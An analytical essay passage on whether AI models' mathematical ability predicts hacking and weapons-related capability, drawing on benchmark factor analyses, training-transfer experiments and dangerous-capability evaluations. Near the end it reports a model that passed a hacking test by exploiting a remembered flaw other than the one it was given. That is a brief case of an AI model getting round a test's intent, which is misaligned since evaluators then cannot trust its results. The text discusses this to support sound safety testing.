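In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran this analysis on 26 chat models, all far weaker than today's, using 12 tests that included school and competition mathematics, medical questions and common-sense puzzles. The first component captured 70.8 per cent of the variance. They then compared each model's score on this component with its score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help an attacker. Models with more general ability usually had more weapons-related knowledge too, with rank correlations of 0.88 for biosecurity, 0.81 for chemical security and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (The paper reports these with a minus sign because it counts less of this knowledge as a better score.)

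Later studies with newer models found much the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor behind the scores of 156 models on 10 tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard of 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning-effort setting. Its main results are based on only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 tests.

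The research group Epoch AI has built a whole index on the idea. Its Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, even though few models have taken all the same tests. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and a model with capability C should score

1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D))).

The formula predicts that a model will get half marks on a test whose difficulty equals the model's capability. A fitting program finds the capability and difficulty values that best match all the known scores, and Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, but its predictions are close to the real scores, which would not happen if the tests measured unrelated things. Even so, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, says that a model can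 lead in coding and trail in another field.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) describes a principal component analysis of the index's data, done to find what the index's single number leaves out. The first component captured only about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the tests of competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming had nearly equal weights.

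| Study | Models | Tests | Variance on the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 12 | 70.8% |
| Ren and colleagues, base models (not yet trained to chat) | 27 | 12 | 78.3% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023, from an index of 39 | About 50% |

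Epoch AI's figure is probably lower because its tests are more varied, including video, computer games and operating desktop software. It also had to estimate many missing scores. The higher figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 between tests. Ren and colleagues, for instance, report an average correlation of 0.675 for their chat models, for which the formula gives 70.2 per cent, almost exactly the share they found.

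The second component in Epoch AI's data was much smaller and only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to agentic tests, in which a model carries out a long task with tools, such as office work in a simulated company. It gave negative weights to vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's. Breaking into a network is also a long task with tools. Epoch AI did not test whether hacking belongs with the agentic tests, but if it does, skill at very hard mathematics predicts hacking skill less well than the general factor alone would suggest.

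Skill in mathematics is strongly linked to skill on written questions in biology and chemistry. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) tested 29 models on 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by specialists in many subjects. If a model could be good at mathematics and bad at biology, questions from the same subject should have tended to stump the same models. But a question's subject accounted for only 3.5 per cent of the variance in the main components. Simulated models with only one ability produced 3.1 per cent by chance, and evidence of separate abilities would have required more than 4.2 per cent. The simulations also showed that a study this small could miss modest differences between subjects. On an older and easier test, *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) puts the correlation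 between ability in science, technology and mathematics and ability in everything else at about 0.97.

There is much less evidence on whether mathematical skill predicts skill at hacking. Epoch AI's general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so the institute had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*. The large studies of the common factor therefore mostly measured skills other than hacking. The correlation of 0.86 from 2024 does concern cybersecurity, but it comes from multiple-choice questions.

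### A worked prediction

The forecast depends heavily on the size of the correlation. Suppose that models' scores in mathematics and hacking together follow a two-dimensional normal distribution (bell curve). Suppose also that a new model is 2 standard deviations above average in mathematics, and that models become dangerous at 1.5 standard deviations above average in hacking. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows where danger begins on such a scale, and a proof of an open problem isn't a score on any test in the tables.

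If the correlation is ρ, the best guess for the model's hacking score is ρ times its mathematics score. Models with the same mathematics score scatter around that guess with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.8:

- The expected hacking score is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.
- The scatter is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6.
- The threshold is (1.5 − 1.6) / 0.6 = −0.17 standard deviations from the expected score, which means just below it.
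- A normal variable exceeds that point about 57 per cent of the time.

With a correlation of 0.4, the expected score is only 0.8 and the scatter grows to 0.92. The threshold is then 0.76 standard deviations above the expected score, so the chance of crossing it is about 22 per cent. Someone who knew nothing about the model's mathematics would use the average of 0 and the full scatter of 1, and estimate the chance at about 7 per cent.

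Epoch AI's figures suggest a value between 0.4 and 0.8. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Treating 0.68 as an ordinary correlation gives a chance of 42 per cent.

| Correlation | Strong in mathematics (2), danger at 1.5 | Strong in mathematics (2), danger at 2.5 | Average in mathematics (0), danger at 1.5 |
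|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 57% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 0.68 | 42% | 6% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 22% | 3% | 5% |
| 0 | 7% | 0.6% | 7% |

The estimated chance that a model is dangerous changes more with the threshold than with the correlation. If a hacking score of 2.5 or more counts as dangerous, the chance is only 7 per cent even with a correlation of 0.8, though that is still about eleven times what it would be without the mathematics result. Unless the correlation is perfect, the expected hacking score is also less extreme than the mathematics score, so a model that is exceptional at mathematics will probably be good at hacking, but probably not as exceptional.

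### Weak models, strong models and the calendar

All these correlations come from samples that mix weak models with strong ones. The tests behind one of Epoch AI's measures cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart differ on almost any task. Ren and colleagues' sample included a Qwen model with half a billion weights, which could do very little. But the people who worry about Astra want to compare it with its rivals, and the correlation may be much lower among those models.

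The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose the correlation across all models is 0.8, and the spread of mathematical skill among the leading models is a third of the spread among all models. Their correlation with each other is then

(0.8 × ⅓) / √(1 − 0.8² + 0.8² × (⅓)²) ≈ 0.41.

Skill in mathematics would therefore be a weak guide to which of several leading models is the best hacker. But the forecast for a model 2 standard deviations above the average of *all* models would still be 57 per cent, not 22, provided the line stays straight at the top. That forecast depends only on the line and the scatter, and the leading models still lie around the same line with the same scatter of 0.6.

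Skill in mathematics may not predict skill in other fields among the strongest models, and tests are least able to settle the question for those models. Sharma and colleagues found that their questions measured ability most precisely among middling models and much less precisely among the strongest. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information about models. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which they also thought were most relevant to real risks.

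Skill in mathematics and skill in hacking may be correlated only because both improve as developers train models with more computing power. If each had a correlation of 0.9 with training computing power, and they had no other connection, their correlation with each other would still be 0.81. Correlations this high are plausible, since Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between computing power and general ability in base models, and weapons-related knowledge correlated about as strongly with computing power as with general ability.

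Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting from each score what the model's release date would predict, since companies rarely publish how much computing power they use. When he repeated the factor analysis, the main factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the true drop could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 percentage points. Ryan Kearns, whose thesis Zhu followed, had adjusted an older leaderboard for the scale of the models, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Some link between the tests seems to remain after either adjustment, but it is weaker than the raw figures suggest.

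Skill in mathematics can predict skill in another field if a shared cause still drives both, but a proof is less informative to people who already know about that cause. Someone who knows that a model is the newest and largest from a leading company already expects it to be good at hacking, so its proof of a theorem adds only the information from the correlation that remains after adjusting for those facts. The forecast fails if the developer improved the model's mathematics in a way that did not improve its other skills. Experiments that train models on mathematics and then test them in other fields provide more direct evidence about this than any table of scores.

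Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all. Both worlds would produce roughly the same pattern of scores. Epoch AI took the pattern it calls "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics. In that world, proving a theorem is mainly evidence that the developer had a large budget and spent some of it on mathematics. The same developer has probably spent money on programming and security too, so the theorem is still some evidence of skill in those fields, but it is weaker evidence of skills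 that no customer asks for.

### Uneven ability

Averages over many models hide large differences among each model's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls AI capabilities "jagged". The models it describes could answer expert questions in mathematics and science but had trouble counting objects in a picture.

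METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured some of these gaps using the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons from nine existing benchmarks. For contest mathematics, science questions and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter and lagged about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured in a different way, took about 20 months to double.

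These figures are old, and the models have improved a lot since, but the pattern still matters for the forecast. Two abilities can grow at the same rate, and so have a nearly perfect correlation over time, while one is years ahead of the other. A breakthrough in mathematics could then accurately predict what the models will do in another field in two years but be misleading about what they can do there now. METR's comparison left out cybersecurity and laboratory biology, although it named a test of each as worth adding. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a similar measurement for cybersecurity. Its estimate from February 2026 is a doubling time of 4.7 months, which is within the range METR found for mathematics. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than that trend predicted.

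Mythos Preview shows how an AI system's skill can jump in a single field. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that it was about seven months ahead of the previous trend on Epoch AI's cyber index, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Yet it belongs to the Claude family, and *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) shows that Claude models had mostly scored lower on mathematics than their general level would predict, and higher on software. The gap in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and by November a mathematician was using Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who had watched only mathematics scores for signs of dangerous hacking ability would have paid too little attention to Claude models.

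*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues mainly that as models become more intelligent, the danger they pose grows unevenly across fields. It predicts that the danger will rise first in cybersecurity, because the work happens entirely on computers and training rewards skills that are easy to check.

Someone who defends the forecast can reply that it already allows for unevenness. With a correlation of 0.8, the unevenness appears as a scatter of 0.6, which is why the answer was 57 per cent and not 100. Zhu's results suggest how much of the variation is predictable. He hid one test at a time and tried to predict the models' scores on it from the other eleven. For four tests of professional work and tool use, a plain average of the others accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, and using three factors raised this to 81 per cent. A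 single test would account for less, about 62 per cent, which is the square of the average correlation between two tests in his data (0.79). Unevenness is therefore a good reason to prefer a broad set of scores to mathematics alone, but mathematics scores are still informative.

Specialised provers are a harder case because the samples don't include them. A program that can output only Lean proofs can't take a test of hacking or biology. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores before it includes a model in its index, and it warns that highly specialised models may receive low scores despite great ability in their own field. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human go players but could do nothing else. The correlations describe models built to do many things, so putting a prover's olympiad medal into the formula would give a meaningless number. Before applying the forecast, one has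 to know what kind of system produced the theorem. This is easy to tell for Astra and Claude, which are general-purpose models, but harder when a company connects a general model to specialised tools and publishes only the proof.

### What a mathematics result can justify

A strong result in mathematics from a general-purpose model is a good reason to test it for hacking ability and for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry before releasing it. In the worked example, such a result raises the estimated chance that the model is dangerous from 7 per cent to between 22 and 57 per cent. Even the lower figure would justify spending weeks on tests if the possible harm is grave.

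A strong result in mathematics doesn't justify assuming how tests for dangerous abilities will come out. If the correlation is 0.8, a company that treated every model with such a result as dangerous would be wrong 43 times in 100, and if it is 0.4, 78 times in 100. That error rate may be acceptable for a short delay while testers work, but it's a poor basis for withholding a model indefinitely when testers could measure what it can do. A weak result in mathematics doesn't justify skipping the tests either. With a correlation of 0.4, a model of average mathematical skill has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, not much less than the 7 per cent for a model about which nothing is known.

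A model's skill in mathematics still matters after it passes a safety test, because tests miss some dangerous models. Suppose a hacking test catches nine out of ten dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. A pass would lower a 7 per cent chance of danger to 0.7 per cent, but it would lower a 57 per cent chance only to 12 per cent, which is still higher than the chance for an untested model about which nothing is known. A developer whose model has just settled a famous conjecture therefore has reason to test it more thoroughly than usual. A second test of the same quality would cut the 12 per cent to about 1 per cent, but only if it doesn't miss the same models as the first.

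## Whether training on mathematics produces the other skills

Skill in mathematics and skill in programming could rise together across hundreds of models without either causing the other. To judge whether limits on mathematics would make AI safer, we need to know how training a model on less mathematics would affect its other skills.

Mathematics training may build general reasoning, which the model then applies elsewhere. If so, a model with less practice in mathematics would also be worse at hacking, and limiting that practice could reduce the danger. Alternatively, broad training on text, code and many kinds of problem may produce mathematical skill along with everything else. Skill at proofs would then be a warning sign of a powerful model, and restricting mathematics would remove the sign but leave the danger in place. A third possibility is that each skill needs its own training. In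 that case, skill at proofs is poor evidence of hacking ability, and a regulator should ask whether the developer trained the model on security tasks.

The effect of training on mathematics may differ between fields, since it could improve a model's programming without improving its skill in biology. In any field, though, only limits on training could make a model less dangerous, because stopping people from using a finished model to prove theorems would not change what else it can do.

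### What could carry over

Training on checkable answers reinforces any habit that leads to more right answers. In mathematics, these habits include splitting a problem into parts, going back after a contradiction and checking a result by a second method. Programmers use the same habits to find bugs, and doctors use them to work through difficult diagnoses.

Checking matters most in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake in about 37 per cent of attempts. If it learns to catch and repair nine in ten of its mistakes, it will finish with none uncorrected in about 90 per cent of attempts. Over 500 steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from under 1 per cent to about 61 per cent.

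In *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, OpenAI (2026) based its hopes for biology and medicine on AI's ability to keep a complicated argument coherent and connect ideas from distant fields.

Persistence over hours or days is harder to attribute to mathematics training. In Claude Mythos Preview's attack on AES, some of the persistence came from the researcher who urged the model on. Software around the model can also keep it working. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model hands parts of a proof to fresh copies of itself and drops the approaches that fail. The hardest proofs took more than 300 copies.

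Training on mathematics cannot teach a model facts about other subjects, such as how an operating system manages memory or what a particular gene does. If habits carry over, the training should help most on problems that contain nearly everything the solver needs, as in much of programming, and least on problems that depend on recall.

### The same problems, taught in two ways

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights, on about 47,000 mathematics problems and nothing else. One copy learned from its own attempts by reinforcement learning. Another learned to imitate a larger model by supervised fine-tuning. The larger model wrote solutions, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer and trained the copy to reproduce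 them token by token.

| Test (scores in per cent) | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

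Both copies became much better at mathematics, but the one trained by imitation lost about a quarter of its programming score and more than a third of its score for following instructions. It had changed far more than it needed to. The researchers counted the tokens in each copy's answer that had moved up or down from their place in the original model's ranking. On one word puzzle, the count was 15 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning and 390 for a copy trained by imitation. When asked to write a resignation email, the copy trained by imitation filled its reasoning with "Hmm" and "Wait", which don't help in writing an email, though they may help in solving an equation.

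*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone preserved a more even set of skills than imitation did, but produced limited gains outside mathematics. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model trained to find counterexamples improved on other kinds of mathematics only during the reinforcement learning stage.

It is harder to say how much skill carried over. Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain within it. For the four other reasoning tests, the copy trained by reinforcement scored about 80 per cent on this measure, but the figure falls to about 15 per cent without the planning test, on which its score rose sixfold. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same untrained model scored 54.3 per cent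 on the same planning test, compared with 10.7 per cent in Huan and colleagues' study. The model could probably already do much of what the test required, but had failed to give its answers in the expected form. Mathematics training may have improved how it finished its answers rather than given it a new ability to plan.

### When other researchers tried it

Cheng and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning on the original Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3, using nearly the same problems. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller Qwen model and 5,000 problems. The table gives the change in percentage points after training on mathematics alone.

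| Experiment | MATH500 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | HeadQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues, Qwen, 14 billion weights | +27.4 | +10.9 | +15.1 | +2.6 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen, 14 billion weights | +11.9 | +5.9 | +4.9 | +0.9 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Gemma, 12 billion weights | +2.0 | +0.3 | −2.2 | −0.5 |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen, 4 billion weights | +25.7 | not tested | +9.0 | not tested |

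Gemma barely improved at mathematics, so its lack of improvement elsewhere is weak evidence against transfer. In both large Qwen experiments, programming scores rose about half as much as mathematics scores or a little less, while scores on medical questions hardly changed, which fits the prediction about recall.

The GPQA gain in Yang and colleagues' experiment is less impressive than it looks. Mathematics training raised the model's score from about 11 per cent to about 20, but guessing among GPQA's four options would score 25. This suggests that the model was still often failing to give a usable answer. Training on science questions raised the score to 37 per cent.

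In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the Qwen model trained by imitation scored higher than the one trained by reinforcement on competition mathematics and on GPQA, but its programming score fell from 29.4 to 18.8. Gemma, which was trained to imitate a Qwen model's solutions, fell from 30.5 to 8.9 in programming. Some scores on other tests fell to zero, more likely because the models stopped answering in the required form than because they had lost all their knowledge. A high mathematics score is therefore weaker evidence of general ability if a model may have reached it by imitating a stronger model's solutions.

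In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical about transfer. They compared 18 published models with their versions before reinforcement learning. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 on questions about medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 mathematics problems. It got better at mathematics and programming but worse at the rest, and the gap between mathematics and the other fields grew with longer training.

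These results conflict less with those of Huan and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both groups found that mathematics training helps with programming. Hu and colleagues gave more weight to subjects that depend on knowledge. Their small model had also already learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so it had fewer new habits to learn from mathematics training. They found an average gain of 1.4 points outside mathematics when they started with a different model.

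None of these experiments measured whether mathematics training makes a model better at breaking into computers or at laboratory work. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) provides the nearest evidence, from a small model for security analysts. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 5.8 points on tracing software flaws to their causes and by 9.7 points on recognising attackers' techniques. But the training combined mathematics with security problems and practice in following instructions, so the effect of the mathematics can't be separated out. All these models are also far smaller than Astra or Claude, and much longer training might teach habits that a few hundred rounds do not.

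### Learning new methods or choosing among old ones

Cheng and colleagues gave 240 questions to the Qwen model before and after mathematics training, collected 16 answers to each, and sorted the answers by method. The model used an average of 3.24 methods per question before training and 2.66 afterwards. On one programming question, it used three methods before training and only binary search afterwards. About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a method that had not appeared in the 16 earlier answers to the same question, though the model might have used these methods before training if given more attempts.

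This suggests that training mainly changes which methods a model prefers. The researchers built a simplified mathematical model of the process. With a single training problem, it reduces to this rule:

new share of a method ∝ old share × (growth factor)ᶜ

The growth factor is how many times more often the model uses the method on the mathematics problem after training than before, and c measures how similar the new problem and the mathematics problem look to the model.

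Suppose training raises the share of mathematics problems a model solves by step-by-step calculation from 20 to 80 per cent, a factor of 4, and cuts the share it solves by recalling facts from 80 to 20 per cent, a factor of ¼. Suppose also that a new problem looks half similar to these (c = 0.5), and that before training the model would have calculated 20 per cent of the time on it. Calculation now gets a weight of 0.2 × √4 = 0.4 and recall gets 0.8 × √¼ = 0.4, so the model uses each half the time. Its chance of using the right method has risen from 20 to 50 per cent if the problem needs calculation, but fallen from 80 to 50 per cent if it needs recall. The same training can therefore make a model better at programming and worse at medicine.

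For security, it matters whether training gave the model a new ability or made it more reliable at an old one. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, mathematics training raised the Qwen model's success on a single attempt from 16 to 33 per cent. But given 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems, the untrained model solved 27 and the trained one only 25. That change would help an attacker little if they could try a thousand times and check each result automatically, but much more if they needed a long sequence of steps to work on the first try. The pattern did not hold on BoxNet, a task that the untrained model almost always failed. There, training raised single-attempt success from 4 to 10 per cent, and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent.

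### Whether developers could do without mathematics

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that barring developers from using mathematics problems in reinforcement learning would not even keep models from becoming good at mathematics. Training on 5,000 puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie raised their model's score on MATH500 by 24.2 points, compared with 25.7 points for the same number of mathematics problems. They explain that the model had already learned a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, and almost any practice in reasoning brought that knowledge out. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models readily improved at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other subjects.

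In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), smaller models answered questions about code or science while a stronger model guided their answers. The smaller models generally improved at mathematics, even though none of the questions were about mathematics.

A ban on mathematics training would do little even if such training builds general reasoning, because developers could use code and logic puzzles instead. They already have good commercial reasons to train on code, which is closer to hacking than mathematics is. To keep mathematical skill out of a model, a regulator would probably have to remove mathematics from its initial training text, which would make the model less useful in engineering and science.

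More mathematics training can weaken a skill that worries regulators. When Yang and colleagues trained their model on science and then on mathematics, its GPQA score fell from 38.3 to 25.4 per cent, about the level of guessing. When they trained it on mathematics first, it scored 40.8 per cent. These results count against the idea that mathematics training always improves other skills. They don't offer a way to make a model safe, because a developer can avoid the loss by changing the order.

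### What developers say of their own models

OpenAI's account of the unit-distance result supports the view that broad training produces mathematical skill. A row of n points gives n − 1 pairs exactly one unit apart, and a simple square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Paul Erdős found a cleverly scaled grid with about

n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, that exponent sinks towards 1, and Erdős conjectured that the same would be true of every arrangement. OpenAI's model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed positive δ. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ could be 0.014.

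The grid construction depends on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries create more pairs of points at the right distance. Number theorists knew the tools well but had not expected them to help with a problem about points in a plane.

OpenAI said the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model "rather than from a system trained specifically for mathematics". It had given the model a collection of Erdős's problems to test its ability to do research. The result shows that research-level mathematics doesn't require a specialised prover. But the model may still have trained on a lot of mathematics, because developers routinely use mathematics problems to train general reasoning models. OpenAI's description would be accurate even if that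 training built the model's reasoning.

Anthropic has given a similar account of how Claude Mythos Preview became able to find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Mathematics isn't on that list, though it may have contributed to the reasoning. Code is, and a model that has practised finding and fixing ordinary bugs has already learned much of what it needs to find security flaws. If practice in programming counts as training in hacking, the account isn't evidence against the view that hacking needs its own training.

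Claude's record is also evidence against mathematics as the main source of hacking skill. Epoch AI found that the Claude family mostly lagged in mathematics, yet one of its models, Mythos Preview, showed a jump in hacking ability. That jump would be unlikely if learning to prove theorems were what made models good at hacking.

Both accounts come from companies describing their own products, and neither company published the decisive experiment, which would train two large models that differ only in how much mathematics they practised and then test both for hacking ability. This would be very expensive at the scale of Mythos or Astra, but a developer could easily afford smaller versions.

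### Systems that only prove theorems

If learning to prove theorems were enough to make a system generally capable, specialised provers should have other skills too. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof, which was trained by reinforcement learning in Lean, had solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad together with a companion system for geometry. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the later *Nature* paper, calls mathematics the epitome of complex reasoning. But AlphaProof produces only formal proofs, and Nature Asia (2025) noted that its developers acknowledged limits on other kinds of difficult problem. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a prover that was also trained by large-scale reinforcement learning in Lean, with a separate model to sketch each proof. There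 seems to be no public demonstration of either system breaking into a computer or answering questions about biology.

A system can be excellent at proofs without being dangerous in other fields. Such a system is weak evidence against transfer, though, because it may have gained skills from its training that its Lean proofs cannot show. A fairer test would take two copies of the network, only one of them trained on proofs, teach both to write ordinary programs, and compare how quickly they learn.

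Provers have one skill that is useful outside pure mathematics, the formal verification of software, and some developers now train provers for it. Ganguly and colleagues mention Goedel-Code-Prover, which learned to break claims about code into smaller lemmas. A prover that tries to show a program is correct may instead find an input that makes the program fail, and bug hunters look for such inputs too.

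General models are overtaking specialised provers even at formal proof. Ganguly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5 with no extra training, though Anthropic may well have included Lean in the model's original training. It proved 669 of 672 problems in a benchmark drawn from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, and proved or refuted 597 of 600 statements in an industrial collection for verifying software. On harder statements about translated programs, it proved 1,054 of 2,000 within half an hour each. A policy that allowed only specialised provers, to get the theorems without the risks, would now deny mathematicians a system that solves nearly everything in the standard benchmarks.

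### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have also objected to the idea that theorem-proving leads to general reasoning, in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which appeared on 2 June 2026. A working group of 16 people wrote it after a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

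Much of the declaration concerns risks to mathematics itself. The working group fears convincing proofs that turn out to be wrong, models that use published work without crediting it, and research questions that people choose because machines can handle them. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and to remain responsible for what they publish.

The group also examines why AI companies train general-purpose models on proofs that software can check. It says this strategy often rests on "a further assumption", that skill at proving theorems will extend to general reasoning. OpenAI had published the unit-distance result 13 days earlier, but a general model's success at mathematics doesn't show that mathematics made it general. The training experiments mostly support calling this an assumption, though the same doubt doesn't apply to programming, where several experiments found real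 gains.

The declaration also objects to publicity that "misleadingly uses specific mathematical tasks as metrics" for the general reasoning of commercial products. Huan and colleagues' imitator illustrates the problem, since its score on one competition test rose from 13 to 52 per cent while its programming got worse. Across many models, mathematics scores predict other skills fairly well, so the objection would go too far if it meant that the scores carry no information about those skills. But it is a sound warning against judging a product by one celebrated proof when its developer has said little about the training.

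The working group then lists warfare, oppression, mass surveillance and undermining democracy among the uses of general-purpose models. It warns that mathematicians who fail to act risk becoming complicit, and advises them to choose their tools and partners carefully and, if necessary, withdraw from harmful work.

Helping to train a prover can improve a surveillance system only if skill at theorems extends to other tasks. If it does, the companies' assumption is right, and their mathematical successes are better evidence of general ability than the declaration allows. A critic could say that the working group doubts transfer when companies claim it but relies on it when discussing mathematicians' own responsibility.

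Someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that theorem-proving improves military systems can consistently call the link an unproved assumption and still refuse to contribute, just as an engineer can refuse to approve a bridge that will probably stand. Mathematicians can also be complicit even if skill at proofs doesn't transfer to other fields. The declaration points out that companies use mathematics in their advertising and train general-purpose models on mathematical publications and formal libraries. A famous mathematician who praises a product also lends its maker prestige.

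The two positions are most compatible if training on mathematics improves some other skills but not all. Surveillance systems and many modern weapons depend on software. If mathematics training makes a model better at programming but not at judging medical or legal questions, the model can help build such systems even though the claim about general reasoning is false. The experiments found roughly this pattern of transfer.

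On this reading, mathematicians who withdraw may have good moral reasons, but withdrawing probably won't make the models much less capable, since developers can train on code instead. The working group asks governments for much more public oversight of the AI industry, and advises them to consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases. It does not propose limits on training with mathematics.

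## Evidence from software security

A program is secure if no input can make it do something it shouldn't. One counterexample refutes a claim that a program is secure, just as one counterexample refutes a conjecture about every whole number. An attacker looks for such a counterexample. Several of the results that made AI mathematics famous in 2026 were also counterexamples, including the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture and the construction of a group that is not sofic.

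To security researchers, a flaw is a mistake in software, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw to make a system do what it should not. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about, so they have had no days to fix it. A model can be much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them, or the reverse.

### Searching for flaws and searching for proofs

The search for a proof and the search for a way to attack software both follow exact rules. A computer carries out a program's instructions exactly as written, including the mistaken ones, so a careful reader can work out what the program will do without running it. Both searches can be long, with many dead ends. A serious attack on well-protected software usually combines several flaws, as a long proof combines lemmas that are of little use alone.

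A program can check whether a search for a proof or an exploit has succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges in which each target holds a freshly generated secret string. The model passes only if it breaks in and retrieves the string, so nobody has to read its work to grade it, just as with a proof that Lean has accepted. This makes both kinds of problem suitable for training on checkable answers.

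Just as Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, an automatic hacking test may accept a break-in through the wrong flaw. In one test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw that OpenAI had given it and broke in through a different one that it recalled from published records. ExploitGym guards against this by having a second AI system judge whether the model used the intended flaw.

Astra's shortcut also points to a difference between the fields, because the model succeeded by remembering a fact about one piece of software. A mathematician can define a prime number in a sentence, but a modern browser has millions of lines of code, and an exploit for one version may fail on the next. An attacker who has the source code can work out some of these details by reasoning, but attackers often don't have the code.

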